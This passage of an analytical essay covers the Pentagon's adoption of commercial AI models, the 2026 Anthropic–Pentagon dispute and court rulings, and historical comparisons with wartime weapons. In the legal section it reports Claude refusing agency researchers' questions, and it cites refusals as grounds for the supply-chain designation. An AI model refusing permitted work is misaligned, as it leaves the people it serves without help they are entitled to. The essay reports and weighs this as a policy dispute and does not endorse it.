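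The size of the campaign is also weaker evidence for AI's importance than it first appears. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited months and in some cases years of planning (The Washington Times, 2026). *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that the military probably added targets more slowly once it had used up the original list, since people still had to identify and validate new ones. AI probably helped most after the first few days, when planners had to find new targets quickly.

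### From trial contracts to everyday use

Until 2024 OpenAI's terms of service banned military use. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported at the time, in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support.

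The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts through a lawsuit and published its findings in September 2026. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and give them test data, and they would advise it on strategy in return. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI's engineers could work inside military commands. The government blacked out many passages, so the records are better evidence of how closely the two sides agreed to work together than of what they built.

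One document described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", which would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

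In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 1.3 million people had used the site by May 2026. The total was almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

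Much of this use is ordinary office work, such as planning, filling in travel forms and finding the right policy. In November 2026 an army captain said that a tool his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The number of users therefore shows how widely the military has adopted AI but gives almost no information about its use in combat.

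The agreements of May 2026 covered more sensitive work. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced that eight companies would put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks for "lawful operational use". The eight were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over contract terms.

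The change was more gradual than the announcement made it look. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still settling the details. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and Reflection had not yet released a model.

In July Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that Congress had received no meaningful details about how the military would use or test these tools. She asked whether AI helped to select targets at any stage and how the Pentagon checked the results. She also objected that the Pentagon had cited only the number of users as proof of success. That is slightly unfair, because the Pentagon also claimed in its announcement, without giving examples, that the tools had cut many tasks "from months to days".

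The Pentagon has not expanded its own oversight at the same pace. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an October report by Congress's audit office, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By October 2026 the Marine Corps had nevertheless told units at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts.

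Ellul's argument about competition fits this expansion fairly well. In September the Pentagon's AI chief answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. Rivals can also use the same products. According to a July 2026 C4ISRNet article, Chinese military researchers had reportedly used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems.

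### How long the military waited

The table shows when each company first released its models to the public and when the models reached the Pentagon's classified networks or the company agreed to supply them.

| Model family | First public release | Classified use or agreement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | March 2023 | Joined to Maven in late 2024 | About 20 months |
| Grok | November 2023 | Agreement in February 2026 | About 27 months |
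| Gemini | December 2023 | Agreement announced in May 2026 | About 29 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Agreement in February 2026 | About 39 months |

The true lag for the last three is longer because an agreement comes before use. In early March 2026, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI were still not in use on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Valinsky, in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, says Claude had until recently been the only model on the Pentagon's classified network, while Fortune (2026) calls it one of the only ones.

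Security concerns caused much of the delay. Fortune explains that anyone using a commercial model on confidential data must keep that data from reaching the wrong people through the model's training. OpenAI's delay was also partly due to its own ban on military work, which was in force for more than a year of the 39 months.

Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that clearing a company's AI for secret and top-secret data used to take 18 months or longer, but newer suppliers say it now takes less than three months. These suppliers want the military's business, so their figure may describe the quickest cases. But the Pentagon had a strong reason to hurry, because it had ordered its staff to stop using Claude within six months and needed replacements.

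With a three-month clearance, the military would be using much the same models as the public. Companies now release new versions several times a year, so an 18-month clearance would have left soldiers with models several generations old.

### Cyber models that agencies had before the public

The order may already be changing for the most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that can find security weaknesses in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. At first, Anthropic gave a preview only to selected companies and other organisations, including some public bodies, so that they could protect their systems.

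The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, was reportedly using Mythos by 1 May, when the public still had no access to it. Breaking Defense notes that this was despite the administration's attempt to ban Anthropic from government work. Republic World said the same day that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if it was using Mythos, at least one part of the Pentagon had the model.

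The NSA is the only American military or intelligence body that these reports name as a user, and they do not say what it did with Mythos. It may have looked for weaknesses in American networks, broken into foreign ones, or both. The preview was announced as defensive and many of its first users were private companies, so there is no good evidence that the model was first used for military purposes. Civil and state users seem to have received it at about the same time, before the public.

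The 2025 contracts could give the Pentagon a similar head start with other models. They required all four companies to brief it on the risks of upcoming models and features so it could "avoid strategic surprise". A military that learns about a capability before its release can start planning to use it before the public knows it exists. One released model is not enough to establish a new pattern, but the public release date is becoming a less reliable guide to when a government first has access.

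## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under terms that barred two uses. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and when the company refused in February 2026, the Pentagon began replacing Claude with models from Anthropic's rivals. The dispute tests whether a developer can limit military use of an AI model after delivering it.

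### What Anthropic could control

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic was the first frontier model developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

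The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without human involvement.

After delivering a model, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. It could not see what users typed into Claude Gov, and it could not alter or switch off the model. To make changes, it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before anyone used it. Anthropic could train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, but testers could discover the refusals and reject the model.

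### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email from December. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

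Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

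Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in the military's systems.

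Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Its only detailed justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

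### The Pentagon's argument

In a democracy, elected governments and legislatures decide what the armed forces may do, and software executives do not answer to voters. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would have to keep track of many private codes of conduct during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he points to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

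Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. No commander under attack could safely depend on such a call. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and described the proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions may be accurate, since requiring a call for an exception would also give the company a say in operations.

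The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, accepting the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But its needs could change during a war, when it would not want to renegotiate a contract.

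### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for such weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A developer has usually studied its model's failures more closely than anyone else, so customers should give its warning weight even when they are free to ignore it. But this objection would weaken as models improved, and would no longer apply once they were reliable enough.

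Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, officials may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, but have never had the staff to read and combine them all. A language model could do much of that work. "All lawful uses" would then permit surveillance that legislators had never considered.

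The Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest on surveillance, because Congress can change the law and a company has no special authority to decide what the law should be. But a company that declines to sell something does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That answer is good in principle, but it was less reassuring while the Pentagon relied on Claude, because a supplier that can't be replaced quickly has something close to a veto.

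### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | Court of Appeals, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
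| 25 September | Court of Appeals, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum supported the finding of retaliation because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The ruling did not prevent the Pentagon from choosing another supplier.

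The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review explains, Judge Gregory Katsas and the majority in Washington held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

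The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in combat. The refusals seem to be weak evidence about Claude Gov, because in the 2025 case the government cited before Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

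Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading is broad enough that it could apply to almost any developer, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and judges have long been reluctant to overrule a defence secretary on security during a war.

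### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI, Google and the six other companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. Readers cannot tell from that general phrase what exceptions, if any, each company negotiated.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the principles OpenAI published on 8 July. OpenAI says its contracts still rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". This list is longer, on paper, than Anthropic's.

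There are two likely explanations for why the Pentagon accepted these terms from OpenAI. The clauses may only repeat what law and policy already require, in which case the Pentagon gave up nothing. Or it may have granted OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic, which would suggest that it objected more to Anthropic than to the limits. Amodei took a view close to the first in an internal memorandum, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was judging a competitor that was taking his business.

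OpenAI's statement is its own summary, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the contract records are heavily redacted. The published ban is also narrow. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is probably not "directing" an autonomous weapon, so the ban would not rule out a system like Maven.

### The position in early December 2026

Michael told reporters on 10 September, after the 180 days had run out, that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Michael had a clear interest in saying so. On 20 November he said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities",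 according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes a CNBC interview. This suggests that the move was complete or nearly complete, though he left open whether anyone still used Claude for other work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

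Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Hegseth's wider ban, so defence contractors may use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation. But in the California case, the government argued that nobody had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her March order.

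Other parts of the government had meanwhile resumed dealings with Anthropic. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with the company again, Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials. At the start of December, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, but Anthropic did not publish their severity.

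### Bargaining power when rivals can take over

Anthropic's influence over the Pentagon depended on how long it would take to replace Claude. In February the military relied on Claude and was about to go to war, which is probably why Hegseth considered forcing the company to supply it. Michael later called relying on a single model a mistake. Within about seven months the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work to suppliers that accepted its terms. Project Maven had similarly continued with other suppliers after Google withdrew in 2018.

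Anthropic had more power than the atomic scientists whose petition never reached Truman, because it could withhold future models and go to court. It used that power to keep Claude from being used in two ways, but it could not stop the military from pursuing those uses with another company's model. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude.

Anthropic estimates that refusing also cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could afford the loss because most of its customers are civilian, and it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small developer that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

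The renewed interest in Mythos suggests that the government is more willing to overlook a dispute when it badly wants a particular model. The developer has that advantage only until a competitor catches up. Ellul's argument about competition between states also applies to suppliers, because one company can offer what another refuses to sell. A limit that all the leading developers insisted on would have been much harder for the Pentagon to avoid. In February, however, Hegseth could tell Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

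## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The public could use Claude for about 20 months before it became part of the Pentagon's Maven system, while the atomic bomb never had a civilian user. The table compares all the cases and adds the V-2 rocket and the first electronic computers.

| Technology | Who paid | First application | Ready in time? | Could the enemy retaliate in kind? | Prior ban | Who decided | Outcome |
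|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Chemical companies; the army for the attack | Civil | Yes | Not for five months | Hague rules, disputed | German army command | Used, 1915 |
| Atomic bomb | US government | Military | For Japan, not for Germany | No | None | President and a few officials | Used, 1945 |
| V-2 rocket | German army | Military | Yes, but inaccurate | No, though Allied bombers did more damage | None | Hitler | Used, 1944–45 |
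| Japanese germ weapons | Japanese army | Military | Yes, but unreliable | China could not | Geneva Protocol, signed but not ratified | Army leaders | Used, 1939–42 |
| German nerve agents | German state | Military (stockpile) | Yes | With older gases only | Geneva Protocol | Hitler and senior officers | Not used in the war |
| Anglo-American germ weapons | British, American and Canadian governments | Military (stockpile) | Cattle cakes yes, anthrax bombs no | Britain feared so | Geneva Protocol, not ratified by the US | Political leaders and military chiefs | Not used |
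| Recombinant DNA | Civil research funders; the Soviet state for weapons | Civil | No modified germs in Soviet stockpiles by 1990 | The test never came | Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet leaders, for the weapons | No known combat use |
| Electronic computers | British and US governments | Military | Colossus yes, ENIAC no | Not relevant | None | Codebreakers and army | Used in war, then sold |
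| Large language models | Mostly companies | Civil | Yes | Rivals have similar models | None | Pentagon and suppliers | Used in planning strikes, 2026 |

States funded the weapons they held back and most of those they used, so military funding does not explain why some were used and others were not. The columns on retaliation, bans and decision-makers look more promising. The V-2 is useful for testing these explanations because Germany fired it while keeping its tabun in storage.

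### The V-2 rocket

The V-2 was the first ballistic missile to enter service. It burned its fuel in about a minute, coasted to the edge of space and fell on its target faster than sound. It originated with people who wanted to travel in space. Wernher von Braun, later its chief engineer, belonged to an amateur rocket club in Berlin as a student. Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?* describes a demonstration where both of the club's small rockets failed to launch, but von Braun impressed the army officer Walter Dornberger. In late 1932 the army arranged for him to write a secret dissertation on liquid-fuel rockets, according to the historian Michael Neufeld in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019).

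The army paid for the work but did not say what weapon it wanted, so the engineers proposed one themselves, partly to keep their funding. Dornberger (1963), in *The German V-2*, recalls that his superior told him in January 1936 to prove the rocket's military value if he wanted more money. Two months later Dornberger, a former artilleryman, specified a rocket that would carry a hundred times as much explosive as the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918, and carry it twice as far. He says his group never received a written requirement from above.

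Dornberger thought that rockets, like atomic energy and aircraft, had to start as weapons because no company would spend hundreds of millions without a prospect of profit. He was probably right about large rockets in the 1930s. Robert Goddard and the other private inventors of the time had very little money, and German industry was not interested.

Germany fired its first V-2s in September 1944. By Dornberger's count, 1,115 fell on England and 2,050 on the Continent. They killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two per rocket. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, points out that the V-2 was accurate enough to aim only at a large urban area, and that each one cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, the simpler flying bomb. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, Neufeld (2020) calculates that at least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died digging the underground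 factory and assembling rockets there, more than the number of people killed by V-2 attacks. Dornberger's article does not mention these prisoners.

Dornberger argued that the V-2 came two years too late to affect the war. Neufeld replies that it came too early, because the accurate guidance and nuclear warheads that later made missiles so dangerous did not yet exist. Neufeld's view is more convincing, since even Dornberger admits that the warhead did no more damage than an ordinary bomb of the same size. Hitler ordered the rocket into action before it was fully developed, and his propaganda minister had promised the public revenge for the bombing of German cities. Evidently, leaders can send a weapon into combat despite its poor military value if they want it for other reasons.

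After the war, American scientists sent instruments into the upper atmosphere on captured V-2s, and in January 1958 von Braun's team launched the first American satellite. Neufeld estimates that the German programme brought forward long-range missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade.

### The first electronic computers

British Post Office engineers built Colossus for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who began using it in early 1944 to help read messages that the German high command sent by teleprinter. It was probably the first electronic computer in regular practical use, although it could be programmed only in very limited ways.

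The American machine, ENIAC, could handle many more kinds of problem. The army ordered it from the University of Pennsylvania in 1943 to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Until then, large groups of women had done this with desk calculators, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 9th*. ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second. It cost $486,804.22, according to the Army Research Laboratory. It was not ready until after the war, and its first job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

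Civil use followed quickly. The army let universities use ENIAC free of charge, and the National Museum of the United States Army lists weather prediction and cosmic ray studies among the machine's tasks. ENIAC's designers then built UNIVAC, which the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I* calls the first successful civilian computer. The bureau dedicated it in June 1951 and used it for part of the 1950 census. *UNIVAC, the first commercially produced digital computer in the U.S, is dedicated* (2010) notes that the University of Manchester had received a Ferranti Mark 1 a few months earlier. So companies were delivering computers about seven years after Colossus started work and about five and a half years after ENIAC did.

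Computers moved from military to civilian use more easily than fission did, because a machine that calculates the path of a shell can also add up a census. Secrecy slowed that move in Britain, where the government kept Colossus hidden until the 1970s.

### Matched pairs

The atomic bomb and tabun both came from secret programmes in the Second World War and were ready before it ended. In each case, the enemy had no such weapon. The United States used the bomb within weeks of testing it, but Germany never used tabun.

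The comparison rules out several simple explanations. Having a finished weapon, or even a monopoly on it, was not enough to lead to its use. Desperation does not explain the difference either, because Germany held back while losing and the United States attacked while winning. The more humane government did not show more restraint. At least three differences remain as possible causes. American leaders knew that Japan had no atomic bomb, while Hitler had heard that the Allies might have tabun and could certainly make mustard gas. The Geneva Protocol covered gas, but no treaty covered the bomb. American officials also expected far more from their weapon. One pair of cases cannot show which of these differences mattered, so comparisons between more closely matched cases are needed.

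In the autumn of 1944, Hitler used the V-2 but not the nerve agent tabun, although the leader, the enemy and the state of the war were the same for both weapons. Allied bombers were already attacking German cities about as hard as they could, so another ton of explosive on London would not make matters much worse for Germany. Gas on London would have started a new kind of attack on German civilians. Hitler had broken so many treaties that the Geneva Protocol can hardly have stopped him, so fear of retaliation is the most likely cause. The officers' preferences may also have contributed, since the army had developed the rocket and wanted to use it.

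American conduct toward Japan in 1945 suggests that a ban can also have some effect. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan but did not use gas, although it had large stocks and Japan could hardly reach American cities. General Marshall raised the possibility of using gas on 29 May, the same day he proposed a naval base as the first atomic target. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but Roosevelt had publicly promised not to use gas first, and nobody had made such a promise about the bomb. The promise was probably only part of the reason, because Japan could have retaliated with gas against American troops or the Chinese, and nobody expected gas to shock Japan into surrender.

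Japan and Britain both developed germ weapons, and both had signed the Geneva Protocol. Japan attacked with methods it knew to be unreliable, while Britain never used its anthrax cattle cakes, so a weapon did not have to be reliable to be used. Two differences could explain why only Japan used its weapons. China could not retaliate in kind, and no civilian minister in Japan had to approve the attacks.

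Japan's use of gas helps to separate the effect of civilian review from that of the threat of retaliation. The Japanese army used gas widely in China but hardly at all against American forces, who had plenty of their own. The same officers had the same weapons in both places, and no minister had to approve either campaign. The enemy was different, so the threat of retaliation probably mattered more than civilian review. The lack of review may better explain why Japan used its germ weapons before they worked.

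In all four cases of use in the table, the attacker believed that its main target could not soon reply in kind, while in both cases of restraint, the side holding the weapon feared that its enemy could. If the prospect of retaliation had no effect on the outcome, any two of the six weapons would be equally likely to go unused. There are 15 such pairs, so the unused weapons would match the two cases where retaliation was feared by chance one time in 15, or about 7 per cent.

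That figure overstates the pattern. The match depends on counting mustard gas as retaliation in kind for tabun, and on ignoring the small Japanese attack on Soviet troops at Nomonhan. Britain also had no anthrax bomb to drop. The United States did not use its germ weapons in Vietnam, even though the enemy could not have retaliated in kind. An enemy's inability to retaliate seems to make first use much more likely, but not certain.

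### Four out of six

States used four of the six wartime weapons in the table, or 67 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different. An exact 95 per cent interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives the range of rates reasonably consistent with the result.

Let *p* be the chance that a state uses such a weapon, and suppose that the six cases are independent. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which four or more uses out of six would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

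15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.22.

The upper limit is the value at which four or fewer uses would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) − *p*⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.96.

The interval therefore runs from about 22 to 96 per cent. Four uses out of six would not be very surprising whether states use fewer than a quarter of such weapons or nearly all of them.

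Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample and these six weapons are included partly to illustrate both outcomes. Choosing different cases would change the result. Leaving out the Anglo-American germ weapons, because the main bomb was never finished, gives four out of five, with an interval of 28 to 99 per cent. Adding the hydrogen bomb and the American and Soviet germ arsenals of the Cold War to the original six gives four out of nine, with an interval of 14 to 79 per cent.

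The cases also influenced one another. Five of the six come from the same war, and Hitler had the final say on two of them. German and Allied restraint with gas partly counts as one case, since each side held back because of the other. Hitler and many of the officers who planned for gas in the 1940s had seen it used in the First World War. If the six cases carry only as much information as three independent ones, two of which ended in use, the interval widens to between 9 and 99 per cent, and we would know almost nothing about the rate.

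Whether a technology counts as used also depends on the period considered. Tabun counts as unused here because the period ends in 1945, but Iraq used it about forty years later. The hydrogen bomb has not been used in war since it was developed in the 1950s, but it still could be.

The count still rules out "always" and "never". Any claim between those two needs evidence about the conditions, and the matched pairs provide more of that evidence than the percentage does.

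### Ruttan's six technologies

People who say that the military uses new technologies first are often thinking of aircraft or the internet, not poison gas. In a 2006 lecture, the economist Vernon Ruttan examined six general-purpose technologies in the United States: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. His book of the same year treats computers and semiconductors as one technology and adds mass production with interchangeable parts, which he traces to government gun factories.

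Ruttan concluded that military research and purchasing drove the development of all these technologies. In 1953 the army paid for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research centre, and as late as 1960 military buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales. Boeing could afford to develop the 707, its first jet airliner, because the air force had ordered a tanker aircraft.

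This is good evidence that the military paid for much of the development, but much weaker evidence that the first application was military. Fission and electronic computers fit that claim, but Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. The Pentagon paid for the computer network that became the internet, yet universities were among its first users and its main use turned out to be email. In his *Review article* (2007) on Ruttan's book, the economist Jurgen Brauer notes that Zeppelin airships had carried some 40,000 paying passengers by 1914, and that interchangeable parts appeared in printers' type and in Dutch shipyards of the 1600s. Ruttan himself recounts that Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany started work on the jet engine with their own resources. Dornberger was wrong to include aircraft in his rule, because civilians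 had them flying before any army paid. Military orders then made the industry much larger.

Ruttan's choice of cases is also open to objection. In a review republished by Mises Wire as *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Higgs says that Ruttan appears to have picked these technologies because he already knew that the government had been important in them. A sample chosen that way cannot show how often military funding produces a major technology. Brauer asks why the book leaves out the shipping container, modern medicines and farming. He also mentions military projects that produced no comparable technology, such as the American missile defence programme of the 1980s.

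Higgs's other main point is that the engineers and money that went into military projects could have gone elsewhere, and Ruttan does not estimate what the country lost. This is a real gap, but Higgs goes too far in assuming that free markets would have done better, because he has no more evidence about that alternative history than Ruttan has about his.

Brauer and Ruttan disagree most sharply about what would have happened without the military. Ruttan (2005) says in *Military Procurement and Technology Development* that nuclear power "would not have been developed at all". Brauer rejects this, and the French reactor patents of 1939 support him, at least for small reactors. He also asks why the government could not have given the money for the internet to its civilian science agency instead, which he thinks might have produced an equally good internet. Higgs similarly regards the military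 label as almost incidental, and says it matters mainly because the US government has put its largest research budgets into defence.

The other cases support this explanation. Dornberger's superior would not pay for rockets unless they had military value, and Ovchinnikov reportedly said much the same about drugs and weapons in the Soviet Union. Governments often pay for weapons more readily than for anything else, so scientists who need large sums have a reason to propose them. The military therefore appears at the start of many technologies because of how governments spend, whether or not they are especially suited to war.

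Biotechnology was the main exception Ruttan recognised. Foundations and civilian agencies paid for almost all of the early research, and human insulin came before any weapon. He also argued that private companies could not be relied on to create new general-purpose technologies, because the returns take too long to arrive. The history of AI supports only part of that argument, since public money paid for much of the early research but companies paid for most of what followed.

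### How far the result carries to AI

The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI belongs with Ruttan's technologies. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that no setting separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They add that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced only two.

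Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France has extracted plutonium from used fuel for decades to make fuel for power stations, and the early British and French reactors produced both electricity and bomb material. Even so, inspectors can count reactors and weigh uranium, whereas nobody has an equally good way to tell what an AI model is for.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts much of this and compares the consequences of the two technologies rather than their physics. Both could cause catastrophic, irreversible harm. The paper also stresses that AI spreads much faster, because anyone can copy a model cheaply once its developer has released the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training.

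As Hatz argued, the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Some of the 43 works in her review borrow concepts such as deterrence or use the bold proposals of the 1940s to win consideration for new ones. For forecasting, however, the differences matter more, because a rate of use among weapons is evidence about AI only if AI resembles those weapons in the ways that affected use. Hatz also reports the warning that nuclear history is a sample of one.

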